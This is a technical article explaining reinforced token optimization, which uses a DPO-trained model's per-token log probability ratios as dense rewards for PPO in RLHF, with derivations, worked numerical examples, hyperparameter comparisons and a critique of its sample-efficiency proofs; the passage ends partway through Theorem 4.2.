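# Using the Log Ratios of a DPO-Trained Model as Per-Token Rewards for PPO

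## Background: one score per response, and what DPO learns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to human judgements of its answers. Usually, people compare pairs of responses, a separate model learns from those comparisons to give each whole response a single score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that its responses score higher. Reinforced token optimization (RTO), which Zhong, Shan and colleagues introduced in *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), adds a reward for every token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step. The rewards come from a model first trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler way of learning from the same comparisons. A token's reward is high if the DPO-trained model gives it a higher probability than the original model does. Zhong and colleagues report better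 benchmark scores than the usual method achieves and offer a theory of why, but RTO changes more than one thing about training, so the theory may not explain the improvement.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the end of the old state gives the new one, so transitions are deterministic. Generation stops at a special end token or at a length limit.

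The policy, written $\pi$, is the language model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $H$ tokens, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(y_h \mid x, y_{<h}),$$

where $y_{<h}$ stands for the tokens before position $h$.

One can also treat the entire response as a single action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out in *From r to Q* (2024) that standard RLHF mixes the two descriptions, because it rewards the response as a single action but optimizes the model token by token.

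### Preference pairs and the sequence-level reward model

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt, a response $y_w$ that an annotator preferred, and a response $y_l$ that the annotator liked less. To turn such choices into numbers, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

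$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so preference data cannot determine the absolute level of the scores.

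A sequence-level reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers often start from the supervised fine-tuned model, a language model already trained on example answers, and add a layer that outputs one number (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) reports that in OpenAI's version, annotators typically ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Each ranking supplied all its pairs at once, so a ranking of nine yielded 36 pairs.

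The learned score is only an approximation, and a policy that maximizes it without restraint tends to exploit its errors. Wang and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained policies against only one of the two. The two models' scores agreed early in training and came apart at high reward, where the model in use gave the policy too much credit. RLHF therefore maximizes the score minus a charge for drift:

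$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. This penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

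### How PPO uses the score

The standard algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. In each round, the current policy writes responses, called rollouts, to a batch of prompts. PPO estimates how good each token was and makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of the better tokens and lowering that of the worse ones. It then discards the batch and samples a new one.

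"Good" here means better than expected. A second network, the critic, predicts from a partial response how much reward is still to come. Call this prediction $V(s_h)$, where $s_h$ is the state before token $h$. If token $h$ receives reward $r_h$, the surprise at that token is

$$\delta_h = r_h + V(s_{h+1}) - V(s_h).$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues showed how to combine these surprises in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds to each token's surprise the surprises at later tokens, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at every step. If rewards are not discounted over time, as is common for language models, the estimate is

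$$\hat{A}_h = \delta_h + \lambda \delta_{h+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{h+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate depends on one reward and two of the critic's predictions. It varies little from rollout to rollout but is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, it equals all the reward that followed minus the critic's prediction. The critic's errors then introduce no bias, but the randomness of every later token adds variance. Intermediate values trade bias against variance, and they also determine how much an unexpected outcome late in the response affects the estimate for an early token.

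Several passes over the same rollouts could move the policy too far, so PPO clips the objective. Let $\rho_h$ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_h \hat{A}_h,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_h,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_h\big).$$

At the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good token's probability by more than 20%, or lowering a bad token's by more than 20%, brings no further gain. The 2017 paper by Schulman and colleagues reports results on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with no limit. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region that takes little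 computation. A trust region is a bound on each update, which an older method enforced with computationally intensive second-order calculations.

Clipping restrains each update relative to the most recent policy. The KL penalty restrains total drift from the reference model, and in RLHF it enters through the reward. Zhong and colleagues write out the per-token reward that open-source PPO implementations use:

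$$r_h = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})} & \text{if } h < H, \\[2ex] r(x,y) - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})} & \text{if } h = H. \end{cases}$$

The reward for every token includes a KL term. This term is a bonus when the policy gives the token a lower probability than the reference model does, but on average over tokens sampled from the policy, it is a penalty. The learned score $r(x,y)$ is added only at the last token.

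PPO training keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Some newer algorithms do without one of them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, has no critic and instead compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

### Why one late reward is hard to learn from

Suppose a 200-token response has one error, an arithmetic slip at token 40. The reward model gives the response a low score, which arrives at token 200. The score doesn't identify which token was wrong. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, multiplies every token's update by that score, so a negative score lowers the probability of the 199 sound tokens as well as the faulty one. These errors average out across many rollouts, because sound tokens also appear in good responses, but this takes a lot of samples. Reinforcement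 learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It worsens with length because the effect of each action mixes with the effects of all the actions before and after it, as Schulman and colleagues explained in 2015.

PPO uses a critic to assign credit to individual tokens. If the critic predicts a final score of 2.0 just before the slip at token 40 and 0.5 just after, then, leaving the KL term aside, the temporal-difference error there is $0 + 0.5 - 2.0 = -1.5$. This penalizes the slip where it occurs, 160 tokens before the score arrives. A perfect critic would assign credit correctly at every token, but a real one has to learn the value of partial responses from the same late scores, and its predictions are poor early in training. PPO with a single final score can therefore distinguish between tokens only as well as its critic can. A reward that already distinguished between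 tokens would leave the critic less to learn, but such a reward is hard to get because annotators compare whole responses and rarely mark individual words.

### What DPO learns

DPO starts from the same KL-penalized objective and avoids reinforcement learning altogether. For any score $r$, the policy that maximizes the objective has a known form, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the score:

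$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is impractical. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that involves no separate reward model. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model that DPO is training, and write $u_\theta(y)$ for its scaled log ratio on a response $y$:

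$$u_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(y_w) - u_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with a scaled log ratio of probabilities in place of the score. Minimizing it takes supervised training on a fixed set of pairs, without rollouts or a critic. The result is the DPO model, $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$, which is both a language model and an implicit reward model. In the original experiments, with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

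The log ratio of a response is $\log \pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Both probabilities are products over tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})}.$$

This identity is exact for any two language models that share a vocabulary, however well the DPO training went. For example, suppose the DPO model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and the reference model gives them 0.25, 0.4 and 0.9. Both models give the whole response a probability of 0.09, so its log ratio is zero, but the tokens contribute +0.69, −0.69 and 0. RTO multiplies each contribution by a scale to get a DPO token reward, which it adds to the usual terms at every step.

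The identity allows a per-token reading but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. The DPO loss depends only on the total log ratio of each training response, and, as Wang and colleagues note, its gradient gives every token in a response the same weight. Any information in the per-token values about particular tokens has to come from how the network generalizes across many pairs.

There is a theoretical reason to hope that it reveals something. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show that for the optimal policy $\pi^*$, with $s_{h+1}$ the state after token $h$,

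$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)} = r(s_h, y_h) + V^*(s_{h+1}) - V^*(s_h).$$

$V^*$ is the expected future reward, minus KL penalties, if the optimal policy writes the rest of the response. The right-hand side has the same form as the critic's temporal-difference error $\delta_h$. If the true reward arrives only at the end, the scaled log ratio of every earlier token equals the change in $V^*$, which is the signal a good critic would provide. But $V^*$ assumes that the optimal policy writes the rest, and the policy in training may be far from optimal. The DPO model is also only an estimate of $\pi^*$, fitted to a limited set of preference pairs.

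For example, the same paper adds two errors to a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview, changing an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. The token log ratios of a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model changed at the altered words and stayed much the same elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues present this as qualitative evidence that calls for larger studies, and a few chosen examples cannot establish how often the log ratio identifies the right token.

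### Two chat benchmarks

Zhong and colleagues evaluate their chat models on two automatic benchmarks that use a language model in place of human judges. AlpacaEval 2 measures how strongly a GPT-4 Turbo judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's own on 805 instructions. It reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) to estimate the result if both answers were equally long. Arena-Hard, from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* by Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), compares a model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of an older version of GPT-4. Its style-controlled score adjusts for length and for formatting such as headers, bold text and lists.

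The adjustments matter because judges reward length. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group behind the public voting site Chatbot Arena, found that length was the dominant style factor in human votes too. On AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues found that asking one GPT-4 model for detailed instead of concise answers raised its raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. On Arena-Hard, asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for more detail raised its raw score from 44.5 to 53.5 but lowered its style-controlled score from 41.7 to 39.8.

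## How reinforced token optimization works

RTO is standard PPO with one more frozen model, which scores tokens. Zhong and colleagues first train a DPO model on preference pairs, then freeze it and train a separate policy with PPO. During PPO, the DPO model only computes probabilities for the tokens in the policy's responses, and these probabilities go into the token rewards. The paper's sample-efficiency proofs cover an idealized version of RTO, not the practical algorithm used in the language-model experiments.

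### The training loop

The algorithm needs a reference model, a set of preference pairs and a supply of prompts. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a copy of the reference model with DPO on the preference pairs, and freeze the result.
2. Make another copy of the reference model. This copy is the policy.
3. Draw a batch of prompts and have the current policy write a response to each one.
4. Compute a reward for every token of every response.
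5. Update the policy and the critic with PPO, discard the responses, and go back to step 3.

The policy starts from the reference model rather than the DPO model, which already fits the preferences, so it can learn what the DPO model learned only through the rewards. Step 3 takes only prompts from the preference data. The DPO model was trained on a fixed set of responses, but in step 4 it scores new ones, which change as the policy changes.

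The response is already complete by step 4, so the DPO model and the reference model can each compute the probability of every token in a single forward pass, without generating any text. The DPO token reward and the KL penalty both compare another model with the reference model, so they use the same reference probabilities.

Step 5 is ordinary PPO. In their chat experiments, Zhong and colleagues use a clipping range of $\epsilon = 0.2$, GAE with $\lambda = 0.95$, and a critic learning rate 18 times the policy's. The critic predicts all the remaining reward, which now includes the DPO token rewards of later tokens as well as the KL terms and the final score. In one configuration, a one-billion-parameter reward model, built from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, provided both the final score and the critic's initial weights. Those weights already contained some information about response quality, but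 the critic still had to learn to predict the token rewards.

### The reward for each token

With $s_h$ again standing for the state before token $h$, the reward in the published version is

$$r^{\text{rto}}_h = \begin{cases} \beta_1 \log \dfrac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)} - \beta_2 \log \dfrac{\pi(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)} & \text{if } h < H, \\[2ex] \beta_1 \log \dfrac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)} - \beta_2 \log \dfrac{\pi(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)} + \beta_3\, r(x,y) & \text{if } h = H. \end{cases}$$

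The weight $\beta_1$ scales the DPO token reward and is 0.05 in the chat experiments.

The KL penalty is the same as in standard PPO, with its weight $\beta_2$ set to 0.01. The $\pi$ in the penalty is the policy that generated the response. Both models in the DPO ratio are frozen, so the DPO token rewards for a given response stay fixed throughout training, while its KL term changes as training updates the policy.

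The last weight, $\beta_3$, equals 1 and multiplies the score from a sequence-level reward model. This score is added only at the final token. Setting $\beta_1$ to zero gives standard PPO with a scaled score.

In the chat experiments, the DPO model and the reward model are separate networks trained on the same preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with rated responses. The policy receives a reward for each token from the DPO model and a single reward for the whole response from the reward model.

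### Why the log ratios can serve as a reward

The paper's justification starts from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the KL-penalized objective. As Rafailov and colleagues also showed, the scaled log ratio of a single token under $\pi^*$ equals the token's true reward plus the change in the optimal value $V^*$. Zhong and colleagues add up these terms over a response. In general the sum is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, y_h) - V^*(s_1) + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big] - V^*(s_{h+1}) \Big).$$

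Here $s'$ is the next state before it is known, and $s_{h+1}$ is the state that actually followed. The last sum compares the value expected after each token with the value that resulted. In plain text generation transitions are deterministic, so every bracket is zero, which leaves

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, y_h) - V^*(s_1).$$

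The initial state $s_1$ is the prompt, so $V^*(s_1)$ is the same for every response to that prompt. Subtracting it cannot change which response is best. It also cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, as $Z(x)$ does in the derivation of DPO.

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the value is 0.4 at the prompt, 0.7 after the first token and 0.2 after the second. The third token ends the response and has a true reward of 1.0, while the first two have a reward of 0. The scaled log ratios are then $0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3$, $0.2 - 0.7 = -0.5$ and $1.0 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Their sum is 0.6, which is the total reward of 1.0 minus the prompt's value of 0.4. The intermediate values 0.7 and 0.2 are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel.

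The cancellation fails if something other than the policy affects the next state. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a language model that uses an external search engine, whose results become part of the text. Suppose a query leads on average to a state worth 0.6, but this time the results are poor and the state is worth 0.2. The log ratios then add up to 0.4 more than the total reward minus the prompt's value. For such a model, the sum of the log ratios depends on chance in the search results as well as on the reward.

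The equation concerns only the total reward for a response, and many ways of dividing that total among tokens would give the same preferences between whole responses, including one that assigns it all to the last token. Zhong and colleagues use the division that the log ratios provide and call it a token-wise reward function. This choice is sensible under the optimal policy because each log ratio then measures how much its token changed the response's prospects.

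So far the argument has used $\pi^*$, which nobody has. The practical algorithm replaces it in one step:

$$\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)} \;\approx\; \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)}.$$

The earlier steps are exact if the transitions are deterministic and the objective is as stated. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the DPO model is an approximation without an error bound. It would be exact if human preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, the network could represent $\pi^*$, and the preference data were plentiful and varied enough for DPO to find it. With a finite dataset, the DPO model can fit its training comparisons and still give poor probabilities for tokens in responses unlike those in the dataset. The policy may start to generate such responses as it changes, and the frozen DPO model is not updated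 on them.

The weights also differ from those in the derivation, where the log ratio has the same coefficient $\beta$ as the KL penalty in the objective that defines $\pi^*$. In the chat experiments, DPO training uses $\beta = 0.1$, the token reward uses $\beta_1 = 0.05$, and the KL penalty during PPO uses $\beta_2 = 0.01$. Zhong and colleagues treat $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ as tuning parameters, so the derivation determines the form of the DPO token reward but not its size. The derivation also gives no reason to add the sequence-level score, since the log ratios of the optimal policy already account for the whole reward.

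### A three-token example

Consider a response of three tokens. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, and the DPO model gives them 0.60, 0.10 and 0.60. Training has just begun, so the policy still equals the reference model and every KL term is $-0.01 \times \log 1 = 0$. The reward model scores the finished response at 1.0. With $\beta_1 = 0.05$, $\beta_2 = 0.01$ and $\beta_3 = 1$, the rewards are:

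| Token | Reference probability | DPO probability | Log ratio | DPO token reward | KL term | Final score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.182 | +0.0091 | 0 | none | +0.0091 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.693 | −0.0347 | 0 | none | −0.0347 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.405 | +0.0203 | 0 | 1.0 | +1.0203 |
| Sum | | | −0.105 | −0.0053 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.9947 |

The DPO part is small. Its largest entry, the penalty on the second token, is about 3.5% the size of the final score. Because the entries partly cancel, their sum is only about 0.5% the size of that score. The reward model's score is positive here, but the DPO sum is negative because the DPO model assigns the whole response a slightly lower probability than the reference model does.

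If the critic predicts zero everywhere, GAE with $\lambda = 0.95$ gives the three tokens advantages of 0.897, 0.935 and 1.020, compared with 0.903, 0.950 and 1.000 without the DPO token rewards. The second token still gets a large positive advantage because it came just before a high score. Its DPO penalty lowers that advantage by 0.035, but the third token's positive DPO reward adds back about 0.019, so the net reduction is only about 0.015.

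In a long response, the final score can have much less influence on the advantages of early tokens. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a final score of 1.0 adds only about 0.036 to the advantage of a token 65 places earlier, if the critic still predicts zero. That is close to the size of the penalty on the second token in the example, and a token's own DPO reward enters its advantage at full size. Early in a long response, and early in training, the DPO token rewards can therefore matter much more than their size relative to the final score suggests. This changes once the critic is trained, because it can then predict a high or low score long before the response ends.

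Once the policy has changed, the KL terms are no longer zero. Suppose that later in training it gives the same three tokens probabilities of 0.55, 0.15 and 0.50. The KL terms become −0.0010, +0.0029 and −0.0022, and the total rewards become +0.0082, −0.0318 and +1.0180. The penalty slightly lowers the reward for the two tokens that have become more likely and raises it for the one that has become less likely.

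All these figures are before normalization. Zhong and colleagues normalize both rewards and advantages to stabilize PPO. Advantage normalization usually subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch's standard deviation, which leaves the relative size of the two reward sources' contributions unchanged. Reward normalization can change the balance if it acts on the reward model's score alone. For example, if the scores in a batch have a standard deviation of 4, dividing them by 4 makes the DPO token rewards four times larger relative to differences in score. We therefore can't tell from the weights 0.05 and 1 how much each source influences training.

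### With or without a sequence-level score

Zhong and colleagues use two variants of the reward. In their chat experiments, they combine the DPO token rewards with the score of a sequence-level reward model, as in the formula above. In their experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, they use the DPO token rewards without that score, which is equivalent to setting $\beta_3 = 0$. The second variant needs no reward model, so the preference data influence the policy only through the DPO model.

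The paper keeps the score in its chat experiments to prevent extremely long or short responses. Such lengths could arise because DPO token rewards add up, so a small average bias grows with the number of tokens. If the policy's tokens have an average log ratio of +0.1, each one adds 0.005 to the reward, and 200 additional tokens add 1.0, as much as the final score in the example. If the average is −0.1, each additional token subtracts 0.005, and the policy gets a higher total reward by stopping early.

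If the ratio used the true optimal policy, length alone would bring no such gain, because the log ratios would always sum to the total reward minus the prompt's constant, however many tokens the response had. This no longer holds when the DPO model's errors lean consistently in one direction. A sequence-level reward model can counteract the problem by giving a low score to a finished response that rambles or ends abruptly. But it gives only one score per response, while the token rewards can keep accumulating up to the maximum length, so a strong enough bias could still outweigh that score.

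Responses have less room to grow in the summarization runs, which limit sequences to 512 tokens. The chat runs allow 1,024 tokens for the prompt and another 1,024 for the response.

The variant of RTO affects what a comparison with standard PPO can establish. In the chat experiments, RTO keeps PPO's final score and adds a second source of reward. In the summarization experiments, RTO replaces the separate reward model's score at the last token with rewards from the DPO model at every token, so both the source and the timing of the reward change.

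### How the recipe changed

Zhong and colleagues first released the paper in April 2024 and presented an early version at a workshop on human feedback at ICML 2024, a machine learning conference. They revised it in February 2025, and it appeared at the main ICML conference that year.

The original algorithm had only two weights, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. Its reward was the DPO token reward minus the KL penalty, with no sequence-level score at any token. This method is now the summarization variant. The early experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, for summarization and dialogue. The dialogue data came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences that Anthropic collected. The later version focused on chat models trained on UltraFeedback and added $\beta_3$.

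| Setting | Dialogue, early version | Summarization | Chat, published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | HH-RLHF, helpful part | Reddit TL;DR | UltraFeedback |
| $\beta$ in DPO training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $\beta_1$, DPO token reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| $\beta_2$, KL penalty | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| $\beta_3$, sequence-level score | none | none | 1 |
| Policy learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000003 | 0.0000005 |

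In the early settings, $\beta_1$ equals the $\beta$ of DPO training, as the derivation suggests. The published chat recipe halves it and reduces the KL weight even more. The DPO token reward therefore has five times the weight of the KL penalty, compared with about three times in the early dialogue setting and twice in summarization. The published abstract reports gains over PPO of 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, which come from the recipe with the additional score. A reimplementation of the April 2024 algorithm would omit that score, so it would train on a different reward from the one used for those results.

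## What the sample-efficiency proofs show

Zhong and colleagues prove two results about sample efficiency, the amount of feedback a learner needs to find a good policy. Proposition 3.2 shows that token rewards have an exponential advantage over whole-response rewards in a search for the best response to one prompt. Theorem 4.2 bounds the error of an idealized RTO that learns from preference pairs. In the published abstract, they describe RTO as proven to find a near-optimal policy "sample-efficiently". But the proposition assumes exact token rewards, which RTO has to estimate, and the algorithm in the theorem differs from the one in the experiments.

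### Proposition 3.2: searching for the best response

Let $A$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $H$ the length of a response, so that each prompt has $A^H$ possible responses. The scores come from an evaluator, for which Zhong and colleagues suggest a powerful language model such as GPT-4. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that this model gives to response $y$. The evaluator prefers $y^1$ to $y^2$ with probability $q(y^1 \mid x)/\big(q(y^1 \mid x)+q(y^2 \mid x)\big)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model with $\log q(y \mid x)$ as the score. The score is a sum of token rewards:

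$$\log q(y \mid x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log q(y_h \mid x, y_{<h}).$$

The learner submits a complete response and receives the exact value of either the sum of its $H$ token rewards or each one separately. Its sample complexity is the number of responses it must submit, in the worst case, to find the highest-scoring one.

The last quantity, $\xi$, describes how concentrated the evaluator's probabilities are. The proposition requires at least one response with $q(y \mid x) \ge A^{-\xi}$, so $\xi$ can be 0 if the evaluator puts all its probability on one response but has to be $H$ if it spreads its probability evenly over all responses. Under this condition, the search takes $A^H$ samples with whole-response rewards and at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ with token rewards.

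The whole-response figure follows from the fact that one response's score gives no information about the others, so in the worst case the learner has to try every response.

Token rewards provide such a link. The probability of a prefix, meaning the first few tokens of a response, is the total probability of all responses that begin with it. No response can therefore be more probable than any of its prefixes. The best response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, so once a prefix falls below that threshold, the learner can discard everything that begins with it. If the learner knows $\xi$, it can search as follows:

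1. Submit any response that it has not yet discarded.
2. Use the token rewards to compute the probability of each prefix, and find the first one below $A^{-\xi}$.
3. Discard every response that begins with that prefix. If no prefix falls below the threshold, keep the response as a candidate.
4. Repeat until every response is either discarded or a candidate, then choose the best candidate.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the case $A=2$, $H=3$ and $\xi=1$, which has eight responses and a threshold of $1/2$. Call the two tokens a and b. Suppose aaa has probability $1/2$ and aab has $1/4$. The two responses that begin with ab share $1/8$, and the four that begin with b share the remaining $1/8$. Even if the learner makes the worst choice each time, it needs only four submissions:

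| Submitted response | First prefix below 1/2 | Probability of that prefix | Responses discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| baa | b | 1/8 | 4 |
| aba | ab | 1/8 | 2 |
| aab | aab | 1/4 | 1 |
| aaa | none | none | 0 |

With whole-response rewards, each submission rules out only itself, so the worst case is eight.

The general bound comes from counting the prefixes at which the learner can stop. The probabilities of prefixes of the same length sum to one, so at most $A^\xi$ of them reach the threshold. Each has $A$ possible next tokens, which gives the proof's count of at most $A^{\xi+1}$ stopping points, but that count covers only one prefix length, and the search can stop at any length. Suppose $A=2$, $\xi=1$ and $H=4$, the best response has probability 0.6, and a branch with probability 0.1 splits off at each of its tokens. The search then has five stopping points, but the formula gives at most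 four. Multiplying the bound by $H$ corrects the error, and the gap to $A^H$ remains exponential.

### The bound at realistic sizes

Zhong and colleagues argue that $\xi$ is usually much smaller than $H$. That is plausible, but $\xi$ is an exponent, and its base is the size of the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a best response of 1,000 tokens, with an average probability of 0.9 per token (a geometric mean). The response as a whole has probability $0.9^{1000}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{-46}$, and

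$$\xi = \frac{1000 \times \ln(1/0.9)}{\ln 128{,}000} \approx 9.0.$$

This is less than 1% of $H$, yet the token-level bound is about $7 \times 10^{50}$ responses to a single prompt. Shorter or more predictable responses bring it down to billions:

| Response length | Average token probability | $\xi$ | Token-level bound $A^{\xi+1}$ | Whole-response count $A^H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 9.0 | $7 \times 10^{50}$ | $10^{5107}$ |
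| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.9 | $3 \times 10^{9}$ | $10^{5107}$ |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $5 \times 10^{9}$ | $10^{511}$ |

In practice, RTO samples one response per prompt in a batch, and the chat runs go through the prompts once. Training can succeed with so few samples because the policy starts from a model that already writes reasonable answers, and because a neural network generalizes from one response to others. The proposition includes neither advantage. It also leaves out the KL penalty, since the goal there is to find a single highest-scoring response.

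### Why correct token rewards matter

The proposition's advantage depends on the evaluator dividing the score among the tokens so that early rewards reflect what can still follow. In the example above, the tokens of aaa have probabilities of 7/8, 6/7 and 2/3, so their rewards are −0.134, −0.154 and −0.405, with a total of −0.693. If the evaluator instead gave every response its entire score at the last token and zero before that, the totals and all preferences between responses would stay the same. But the learner could no longer infer anything about possible continuations from the early rewards, and it would again need eight submissions in the worst case, even though it received a reward at every token.

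The whole-response comparisons behind RTO's token rewards can't distinguish between these two divisions. Because each state contains all the text so far, any two token rewards with equal totals differ only by potential shaping, which adds to each token's reward the change in some function of the state. In the optimal policy's log ratios, that function is $V^*$. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that such changes don't affect the ranking of complete trajectories. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a similar limit for learning rewards from behavior. In problems with an entropy bonus, even full knowledge of the optimal policy determines the rewards only up to potential shaping.

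DPO narrows the choice of per-token rewards because it trains a language model, whose next-token probabilities must sum to one. If DPO learned the correct probability of every complete response, the probability of any prefix would be the sum over the responses that begin with it, and only one set of token log ratios would be possible. With a finite dataset, the log ratios still depend on how the network generalizes.

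The learner can discard a poor prefix because log probabilities are never above zero, so the running total never rises. This pruning rule fails for DPO log ratios, which can be positive, because later tokens can then make up for a poor start. Adding the reference model's log probabilities back would fix this, but PPO doesn't prune prefixes with either kind of reward.

### Theorem 4.2: learning from preference pairs

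Theorem 4.2 starts from preference data, so the learner has to estimate the token rewards. The theorem requires the true reward to be linear, meaning that a token's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta^*$, with unknown weights $\theta^*$. The feature vectors have length at most $L$ and the weight vector has length at most $B$, so each token's reward lies between $-LB$ and $LB$.

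The theoretical algorithm has three steps. It fits the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those under which the observed preferences are most probable. For each response, it adds up the token rewards and uses the total as the Bradley-Terry score. It then makes the reward pessimistic by subtracting a charge for uncertainty:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta_{\text{MLE}} - \varrho\, \|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

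Finally, it computes the policy that exactly maximizes this reward minus the KL penalty.

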